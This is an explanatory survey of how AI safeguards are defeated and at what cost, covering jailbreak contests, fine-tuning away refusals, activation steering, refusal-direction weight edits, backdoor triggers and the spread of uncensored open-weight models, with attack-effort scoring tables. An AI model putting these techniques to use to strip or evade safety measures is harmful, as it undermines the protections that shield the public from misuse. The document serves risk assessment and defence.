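Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 gives a better idea of how skill varies. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and jailbroke them 157,308 times, or about once every 36 messages. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have tried only briefly, so the results don't show how many people lack the ability.

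The success rate per message also varied by model, from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how long it takes to jailbreak leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests that began in November 2023. The time its specialists needed to find universal jailbreaks rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

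A 40-fold increase in time can still be a modest amount of work. If the earlier attack took ten minutes, the longer one would take less than seven hours and cost under $700 for a specialist paid $100 an hour.

The institute's figures and FAR.AI's are also hard to combine. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its test of Claude Fable 5, but it fixed its candidates in advance, whereas a person can change approach after each refusal. The institute's figures date from 2025. Neither set of results therefore shows whether a specialist would now need more than a few hours.

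Anthropic's filters, the Constitutional Classifiers, went through thousands of hours of red teaming, but that total combines many people's work, so it doesn't settle the question either. Timm and colleagues see a lasting effect from such work. Anthropic introduced the filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of defence to its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies then had more than a year to improve their defences before FAR.AI's test.

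Partly for this reason, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse. Nathan Labenz writes in his introduction to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Gleave on The Cognitive Revolution, that Gleave was fairly pessimistic until recently. Gleave points to the monitoring of models' reasoning and internal states, and to how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's products resist requests about weapons.

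### How little skill the weakest safeguards require

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI through DeepSeek's own interface, using requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded almost every time.

| Attack | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control | Success rate |
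|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak, reused unchanged | About 15 minutes | The user's message | 100% |
| New jailbreak | About 45 minutes | The message and the standing instructions | 99.6% |
| New jailbreak with fuller control of the input | About 150 minutes | The message, the standing instructions and a further part of the exchange | 99.6% |

An attacker would have no reason to choose the slower methods, since the fastest one also needs the least access and works at least as well. Somebody had already written the fastest one for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, so the 15 minutes covers only the time needed to reuse it.

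Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. They call the attacks low-skill because none needs complicated software or advanced knowledge of machine learning. However, FAR.AI's own specialists carried them out, and a beginner might take longer to find the published jailbreak, though probably not to use it.

FAR.AI got a similar result six months later with Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests. With one short piece of text, reused unchanged, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%. If tested only with direct requests, both models would have looked about as safe as Claude Fable 5.

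An easy jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if the model is less capable. According to a NIST summary, British and American government testers found that the safeguards of an earlier model, Kimi K3, allowed it to help develop software exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. An attacker who needed the remaining steps would have to jailbreak a better-defended model or complete them without a model.

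## What does it cost to remove safeguards by fine-tuning?

Researchers have spent less than $3 on computing to train models to stop refusing when they had the weights, and about $6 when they used a provider's fine-tuning service. These amounts cover only the training run, and preparing the examples can cost more. On a hosted service, the attacker also has to get the examples past the provider's checks. Restoring knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data costs more than removing refusals, mainly because the attacker has to find or write the missing material.

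### A provider's service or a copy of the weights

A customer of a fine-tuning service needs only an account, a file of examples and the fee, but the provider sees everything the customer uploads. Besides screening the examples and testing the finished model, the provider can use training methods that preserve refusals, as Li, Wang and Li describe in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025).

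*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the main fine-tuning services and found that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock screened uploads but Google's Vertex AI did not. A service also limits attackers to the models it offers for fine-tuning. The strongest Anthropic model that Murphy's team could fine-tune was Claude 3 Haiku, although Anthropic had already released the much more capable Claude Opus 4.

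After OpenAI announced that it would close its self-serve fine-tuning platform, Tessl, a company that makes tools for programmers, noted that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Bedrock.

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights faces no checks but has to find the hardware to train it. Training takes much more memory than running a model, because the computer also stores gradients and other working values for every weight it is changing. Volkov (2024) notes in *Badllama 3* that ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model needs more than 780 gigabytes of memory, or about ten 80-gigabyte processors.

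Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights *W* alone and trains a small correction to them:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, training it directly means adjusting about 16.8 million numbers. With LoRA, *B* might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold about 65,500 numbers, 256 times fewer. Storing the original weights less precisely saves more memory. With both techniques, a single processor can fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters.

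Processors are also cheap to rent. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports paying $88.60 for 109 hours on consumer graphics processors, or about 81 cents an hour. *AlienLM* (2026) gives $2 to $4 an hour for the A100, a data-centre processor. Some companies will run the training for the customer. The experiments in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) mostly used Tinker, a service that fine-tunes open-weight models and charges by the token. Such a service could screen its customers' data, but a customer it turned away could still rent processors and run the training themselves.

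| | Provider's fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An account with permission to fine-tune | The model's file |
| Money | A fee for each job | Rented or owned processors |
| Data | Examples that pass the provider's checks | Any examples |
| Expertise | Getting past the checks | Running standard training software |
| Who can intervene | The provider, before, during and after training | Nobody, if the attacker controls the hardware |

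### Why refusals take so little training to remove

Refusal training doesn't remove a model's knowledge, so the attacker's examples only have to train the model to answer. The model then also answers questions on subjects the examples didn't cover.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much ability the refusals conceal. They tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on 51 examples, and estimated each model's dangerous capability as

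accuracy × compliance rate.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that the model got right. These questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful questions that the model answered rather than refused.

The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, and the fine-tuned models with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed. For a model with 85% accuracy, a rise in compliance from 5% to 95% would raise the estimate, which is accuracy multiplied by compliance, from 0.04 to 0.81. The gap between the estimates before and after fine-tuning grew with model size, because larger models were more accurate. Before fine-tuning, the estimate stayed low at almost every size, so a developer who tested only the original models would have missed most of the increase.

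The accuracy scores probably overstate what the smaller models knew. The smallest model scored about 55% and the largest about 85%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology test.

Fine-tuning also lowered quality ratings for the models' answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Nikolić and colleagues had found only a slight loss on mathematics, so the damage may depend on the task or the training.

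Very large models are still harder to fine-tune. On a machine with eight H100 processors, Dombrowski and colleagues could use their toolkit on models with up to about 300 billion parameters. For the 405-billion-parameter model, they had to write separate code and train a compressed copy.

### How the price has changed

In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents, made it answer nearly any harmful request. A month later, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* put the full cost for GPT-4 at under $245, including about $63 for training and $135 for people to write the harmful requests. GPT-4 was more expensive to train, but most of the $245 was for preparing the data, which the 20-cent figure left out.

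The first reported costs for downloaded weights were also in the hundreds of dollars. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one processor and a budget of under $200 to cut the model's refusal rate to about 1%. Nine months later, Volkov removed the refusals of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and those of the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes for under 50 cents.

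Volkov credits better algorithms for the fall in processor time, from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. These prices also exclude the cost of the training data, for which Volkov reused thousands of question-and-answer pairs from earlier Badllama studies.

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues paid about $50 per fine-tuning job on hosted services and waited 1.5 to 4 hours. Fine-tuning open-weight models on H100 processors took about 15 minutes. Later that year, Li and colleagues reported that each run on OpenAI's service cost about $6 and took 5 to 10 minutes.

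The $6 covers one run of an attack that the researchers already knew would work. It leaves out their earlier uploads, which OpenAI's filters blocked, so it is closer to the cost of reusing the attack than of discovering it. It also reflects the checks OpenAI had in 2025 and models that are now well behind its best.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, describes removing safeguards as far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public. Training costs alone only weakly support "far cheaper". Fifteen minutes on eight processors at $4 an hour each would cost $8, slightly more than Li's run on OpenAI's service. Downloaded weights help the attacker more in other ways, since there are no filters to get past and no account to lose. The claim about irreversibility is better supported, because nobody can recall the copies.

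Expertise is harder to pin down than price. Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and none of the studies timed a beginner.

### Restoring knowledge the model never learned

If the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, removing refusals gives an attacker much less dangerous information. Fine-tuning on a few examples may stop the model from refusing questions about a pathogen, but its answers will lack the details. Training a model not to refuse on one subject also reduces refusals on others, but the facts it learns mostly don't transfer. For example, training it on how one virus spreads does not teach it how to grow another. The attacker therefore has to collect accurate documents across the whole subject, train the model on them and check what it has learned.

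O'Brien and colleagues tested how much protection filtering the training data gives. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dangerous biology. A program flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder filter used a second program to put back flagged documents that looked harmless, but only in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

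To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used the same biology test as Dombrowski's team but dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% and 35%, while random guessing would score 25%. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities. But the unfiltered model scored only 18 points above chance, so the test could detect only a limited loss of knowledge.

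The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning each model on 305 million tokens of scientific text about dangerous biology, in about 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the weights). The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Across ten earlier studies of such attacks, the maximum number of training steps ranged from 8 to 3,000. OpenAI gave no step count for its worst-case study of its gpt-oss models.

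The researchers' comparison defences included circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so an attacker could defeat it without specialist data. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

The main attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. It used about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, counting six per parameter per token for the forward and backward passes combined. That is roughly 5,000 times as many as one pass through 100 short examples on a model of similar size. At $10 an hour per processor, the attack would still cost only $340.

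Computing is therefore a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues agree, noting that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands, and they expect data to be the bottleneck. Their documents came from WMDP, a research collection whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. On that basis, they suggest that an attacker building their own collection could spend tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help.

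That estimate is rough. The $200,000 also paid for test questions and for material on chemistry and cybersecurity, so the biology documents alone cost less. But WMDP is fairly harmless by design, and documents with truly dangerous details would be harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort spent collecting documents affects what a model learns from them.

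An attacker who has the right document can skip fine-tuning and put the text in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Still, an attacker who can find the passage can also read it without a model, which limits how much the model helps.

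Filtering training data probably does little against harmful behaviour that needs no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a small model that another team had trained on text without toxic and harmful material. It resisted fine-tuning to answer harmful requests only slightly better than an unfiltered model did.

The results may not carry over to the most capable models. *Deep Ignorance* used small models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A larger model might work out more of the missing material from the general biology it still knows, or learn it from fewer documents.

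### Can training make refusals harder to remove?

Filtering the training data requires training a model from the start. Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, for example by simulating fine-tuning attacks and adjusting the weights so that the attacks fail. Developers often report that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them, according to a review by Stephen Casper and others cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

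An attacker can choose the training settings, such as how far each step moves the weights and how many steps to run, so a defence that works at the settings its inventors tried may fail at others. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. A separate program rated the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one.

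Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The limit on lost ability matters because the most harmful-looking result is not always useful to an attacker. Without it, the search selected settings that cut Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples scored an average of 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 without it, compared with 0.84 for the most effective specialised method. An attacker with an open-weight model would therefore gain very little from knowing the specialised method.

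Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with extra defences. TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

A defence can appear to work if it is tested only against a weak attack. Against an attack limited to 64 training steps, careful tuning of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 no matter how the researchers tuned Booster.

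An attacker could search for good settings for less than $20, since each of 40 runs on a model with 8 billion parameters would cost under 50 cents at Volkov's price. Software can choose the settings automatically. Larger models were also vulnerable. In searches of 30 runs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93.

*TamperBench* covers defences that rely on refusals, so these failures aren't direct evidence against filtering. But *Deep Ignorance* could have a similar weakness. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their attacks as strong as possible, but their main results come from four fine-tuning runs per model, all with the same learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights, and a wider search might find settings that restore the knowledge faster.

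### Publishing a fine-tuned model

People who use a model that someone else fine-tuned need no data or training skill. If its maker used LoRA, anyone who already has the original model doesn't need to download another full model. Volkov notes that the changes fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, which users can add to their copy of the original.

According to Volkov, someone took 20 days to release a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B without refusals, though that person used a weight edit instead of fine-tuning.

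Publication would also weaken the protection that filtering provides. If one well-funded group paid the tens of thousands of dollars to collect the documents and restore a model's missing knowledge, and then shared the model, anyone could download it and get that knowledge for free.

A model fine-tuned through a service stays on the provider's servers. Its owner can let other people use it through a separate application, but the provider can monitor the traffic and shut the model down. Closing OpenAI's fine-tuning platform will prevent new attacks through it, but an attacker who has already got a model past the checks can keep using it until OpenAI notices or retires the base model.

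## What do activation steering and weight edits require?

Activation steering and weight edits both require control of the computer that runs the model, which usually means having the weights. Studies report computing costs of a few dollars and times from several seconds to about two hours. Researchers needed mathematical skill to discover these attacks, but packaged tools now automate most of the work, and a person who downloads an edited model needs even less skill.

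### How steering works

Steering adds a vector *v* to a layer's activations *h*, and a number *α* sets the strength of the change:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

If *h* is (2, 5), *v* is (1, −1) and *α* is 2, the next layer receives (4, 3). In Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers instead of two. The method relies on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts, such as a tone or a tendency to refuse, roughly as directions in this space of numbers.

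The addition happens in the middle of the computation, so nobody can make it by sending text. Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) write in *Activation Surgery* that an attacker needs the weights, control of the software that runs the model, and the ability to read and overwrite its intermediate values for this kind of interference. A person running an open-weight model on a workstation or private server has all of these, while a customer of an ordinary hosted service has none.

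Providers also have an engineering reason not to offer steering. *Steer2Edit* points out that fast serving systems rely on running the same fixed series of operations every time, and steering changes that series. Extra engineering could solve this, but providers would still have little reason to let customers overwrite activations freely.

### Saving a steering change in the weights

Many layers compute *Wh* + *b*, where *W* is a grid of weights and *b* is a stored list of numbers called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, show that adding a fixed vector is the same as changing the bias:

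(*Wh* + *b*) + *αv* = *Wh* + (*b* + *αv*)

Anyone who can steer a model in this way can therefore save the change in the model's file. This doesn't work for methods in which the added vector depends on the input, such as those *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes, because no single change to the bias can reproduce them.

*Steer2Edit* converts steering into weight edits more selectively. It uses the steering vector to find which parts of the model contribute to a behaviour, then calculates changes to those parts without any training. The result is a complete model that standard software can run, though it behaves somewhat differently from the steered one. In tests that aimed to make models safer, the edited models scored 17.2% higher on safety than the best steering method at the same level of ordinary performance.

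Steering and weight edits need the same access, but an edited model is easier to reuse. Anyone can copy and run it, like the fine-tuned models that people share online, whereas a steering vector is useful only with software that applies it.

Steering may suit an intruder on a company's server better than a weight edit, because it leaves the model's file unchanged. An operator who compares the file with the original would notice an edit but not steering, so Jenny and colleagues recommend checking the computation as well.

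### The refusal direction

Much of the work on these attacks builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared the activations of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, and in each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The researchers also showed that editing the weights could remove the direction permanently, with the same effect as removing it while the model ran.

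The edit cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. That is no cheaper than fine-tuning, which Volkov did for under $2.50 on a model of the same size. But the edit takes less preparation, because it needs examples of harmful requests but not of harmful answers. Like fine-tuning on a few examples, it doesn't give the model knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data.

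On Llama 2 7B, the edit's success rate was 22.6% with the developer's standing instructions in place and 79.9% without them. The higher figure applies here because an attacker who runs the model can leave those instructions out.

Later research suggests that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, and that parts of the refusal behaviour survived when the researchers removed directions. *Minionese* (2026) describes findings that families of directions can control refusal, and that a model may still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal. But this may not make the attack much harder, because in *There Is More to Refusal*, steering along the different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

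### Time and computing

*Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (Chen, Zhang and Pei, 2025) describes a weight edit that plants a hidden trigger, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. The edit took 15.64 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters and a few minutes on one with 13 billion.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four packaged tools that remove refusals from open-weight models. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing a refusal direction.) On models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the fastest tool took about two minutes. The slowest, which searches automatically for good settings, took 30 to 110 minutes.

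*Jailbreaking the Matrix* compares the computing needed for steering and for prompt attacks. On Llama 3.1 70B, its steering attack used 0.53 trillion operations per success, while four prompt attacks used 0.44 to 0.98 trillion. The steering attack took 6.1 seconds per success, and the prompt attacks took 5.2 to 8.9 seconds.

The operation counts look far too low. A model of this size needs about 0.14 trillion operations per token, so 0.53 trillion would cover fewer than four tokens. If the same error affects all five attacks, the comparison may still hold, and it gives little reason to think that steering needs more computing than prompting. But steering does require the attacker to supply the hardware. The researchers ran the 70-billion-parameter model on two data-centre processors, whereas someone who prompts a hosted model uses the provider's machines.

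The attack by Jenny and colleagues replaces some of the model's activations instead of adding a fixed vector. It takes more work because somebody has to prepare it by hand for each request. Trying 32 variations took an average of 9 minutes and 40 seconds on a machine with four data-centre processors. Ranking the answers took up to 10 more minutes and cost 26 cents, and then a person read the top three.

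| Source | Attack | Model | Reported time or cost | Work not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Weight edit | 70 billion parameters | Under $5 | Discovering the method |
| Chen and colleagues | Weight edit with a hidden trigger | 7 billion parameters | 16 seconds | Developing the attack |
| Young | Packaged weight edits | 7 to 14 billion parameters | 2 to 110 minutes | Writing the tools |
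| *Jailbreaking the Matrix* | Steering | 70 billion parameters | 6 seconds per success | Developing the attack |
| Jenny and colleagues | Replacing activations | Llama 4 Scout | About 10 minutes per request | Preparing requests, ranking and reading answers |

An attacker edits the weights once and can then ask any number of questions. Even the slowest edit in Young's comparison took about as long as 11 requests with the method of Jenny and colleagues. This estimate is rough because the models and machines differed, but an attacker with many questions would save time by editing the weights.

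### How strong changes damage a model

Steering must be strong enough to change the model's behavior without making its answers incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B with 313 harmful prompts. At a low strength, all 313 answers were coherent but only one was harmful. At higher strengths, the number of coherent answers fell to 63 and then to 4.

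Xu and colleagues found that with steering, LoRA and other weight changes, a model's ability to give coherent, relevant answers was highest with almost no change and declined as the change grew. They suggest that strong changes push the activations outside the range the model learned to handle in training.

A well-chosen change can do little damage to the model. The edit by Arditi and colleagues lowered Llama 3 70B's score on grade-school mathematics by only 0.4 percentage points, and its score on a test of truthfulness by 2.3 points. Young's results with packaged tools varied more. Depending on the tool and the model, the mathematics score rose by as much as 1.5 points or fell by as much as 18.8, about a quarter of that model's original score. The tool that searched longest for good settings did not preserve mathematical ability best, so more computation doesn't guarantee a better model.

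An attacker therefore has to test the altered model as well as make it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) warns that a steering strength that looks safe on the examples used to choose it may fail on others. Someone who downloads an edited model can rely on its maker's testing but may not know how careful that testing was.

### Why one study avoided comparing success rates

Jenny and colleagues got usable harmful answers from Llama 4 Scout on 32.8% of 520 requests, compared with 7.1% when they asked directly. They declined to compare this with the success rates of prompt attacks because their attacker controls the model's internals and leaves the prompt alone, whereas most prompt attacks assume the attacker can control only the prompt. Another reason is that studies define success differently, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a vague one.

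They add that success rates depend heavily on effort. For requests about cyberattacks, the success rate rose from 39.8% with one hand-made preparation per request to 69.1% with up to three. Each extra preparation took human work that an automated prompt attack doesn't need.

### Are these expert attacks?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) treats lack of skill as an obstacle for many users. Discovering the refusal direction took expertise in how language models work internally, but using it now takes much less expertise.

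10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked models on the hosting site Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. According to the report, removing them required a working knowledge of model internals until November 2025, when a new tool reduced the job to a single command. Simpler tools already existed, but Young could run one of them on only 5 of 16 models, while the new tool worked on all 16.

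People published about 89 new models of this kind a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. This is good evidence that the tool let more people take part, but the tool doesn't explain all the growth. It accounted for a little over half of the new models, and people made the remaining 150 or so a month by other or unidentified methods.

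These numbers include fine-tuned models as well as weight edits. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the files and didn't check its accuracy against human judgements. Classification errors could make the exact totals wrong, but they are less likely to explain a sudden rise after one tool's release.

Developers can make this kind of edit harder by training models to give longer refusals, which cut the edits' success rate from 70–80% to under 10% in work that Young cites. An attacker with the weights could still try fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues found no open-weight model that resisted all their attacks.

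### How widely people use edited models

10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Most accounts that made the originals did not distribute compressed copies. One account with 936 copies has since disappeared from the site, but other people's copies of the same originals can remain. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed in July 2026.

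Some users don't need a suitable computer, because a start-up called Abliteration sells access to edited models on its own servers. Access costs $20 a month, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). The start-up's model from late August 2026 is an edited version of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released earlier that month, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The start-up needed the weights to make the edit, but its customers need only an account. However, the company can see their requests and blocks some kinds of content.

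There is less evidence on downloads. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads of modified models, and the top 20 providers for nearly 86%. Most users therefore seem to rely on a small group of makers and distributors. But download counts don't show whether anyone used the models, or for what purpose.

10a Labs found 1,643 public programs that used or recommended a model without safeguards, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The number of these programs began to grow in mid-2025, before the new editing tool appeared, as it became easier to download and run such models. Easy access to finished models may therefore matter more to users than easy editing. Total use of these models is unknown, partly because people run them on their own machines, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will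 never say 'no'* points out.

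## How do the four kinds of attack rank?

An attack's rank depends on how the developer released the model. Steering an open-weight model takes published research and a rented processor. Steering a well-guarded hosted model requires stealing its weights first, which could take an organised group several months. An evaluator can therefore rank steering, or any of the other three kinds of attack, only for a given form of release.

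The scores below illustrate this for three forms of release: hosted models, hosted models with a fine-tuning service, and open-weight models. The scores are this reference's own, not an evaluation laboratory's, and are as of December 2026. They use the five factors of attack potential and the points in Common Criteria's general table, where a higher score means the attack takes more effort.

### Rules for scoring

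Discovery here means getting an attack to work on a particular model for the first time, starting from published research. It excludes the work of inventing the technique, which smart-card evaluators also stop counting after a set date.

ENISA's smart-card rules distinguish experts from proficient people in a way that suits language models well. An expert can turn a newly published paper into a working attack, or devise a new one. A proficient person can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings that a manual describes. By this test, building a steering attack from a paper takes an expert, while fine-tuning with standard training software takes a proficient person.

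Common Criteria treats the window of opportunity as unlimited only if the attacker runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough samples. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine meets both conditions. A customer of a hosted model doesn't, because the provider can see the requests and close the account, which counts as a sample in these scores.

Equipment is harder to classify. ENISA suggests classing it by purchase price, as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. A data-centre processor can cost more than €10,000, but anyone can rent one for a few dollars an hour, so a single rented processor counts as standard in the scores.

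Very large models need more hardware. According to F5, a security company, the open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 to $4 an hour each, the processors cost $36 to $72 an hour, which counts as specialised equipment in the scores. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that this risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers because the largest open models are difficult to run and fine-tune.

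### Discovering an attack

| Attack | Form of release | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, weak safeguards | Hosted, with or without fine-tuning | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Jailbreak, strong safeguards | Hosted, with or without fine-tuning | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | Hosted with fine-tuning | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
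| Steering, weight edit or private fine-tuning, after theft | Hosted, with or without fine-tuning | 13 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 42 |
| Jailbreak | Open-weight | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | Open-weight | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steering | Open-weight | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Weight edit | Open-weight | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Weight edit, very large model | Open-weight | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

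The least certain score is for jailbreaking a hosted model with strong safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak for that model and found none, so there is no measured time on which to base the score. The score of 14 assumes an expert who works for up to a month and uses dozens of accounts. If specialists still need only a few hours, as the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025, the score falls to 10. The weak-safeguards row has better support, because FAR.AI's specialists developed a new jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 45 minutes.

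Fine-tuning through a provider scores 11 mainly because the attacker has to design examples that get past the provider's checks and may lose accounts. The score for stolen weights assumes about four months' work by experts in both hacking and machine learning, who also need inside information and long access to the company's systems. That score is a rough guess, but even if it were 15 points lower, stealing the weights would still be the hardest attack in the table and in Common Criteria's top band.

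Jailbreaks on open-weight models score lowest partly because there are fewer safeguards to get past. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch off any filters that come with a model.

The ranking depends on how the model is released. On a well-guarded hosted model, a jailbreak (14) takes far less effort than steering (42). But steering an open-weight model (7) takes less effort than that jailbreak. If the provider adds a fine-tuning service, fine-tuning goes from one of the hardest attacks on the hosted model to the easiest.

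### Reusing an attack

Once someone publishes a tool for an attack, differences in skill mostly disappear for people who reuse it. Common Criteria acknowledges that the usual link between expertise and equipment no longer holds when people create attack tools that need little skill and distribute them freely.

| Attack and form of release | What somebody has shared | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
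|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, hosted | A prompt that still works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, hosted with fine-tuning | Examples that still pass the checks | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Steering, weight edit or private fine-tuning, hosted | The stolen weights | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Jailbreak, open-weight | A prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, open-weight | The altered model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
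| Steering, open-weight | A vector and software to apply it | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weight edit, open-weight | The altered model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
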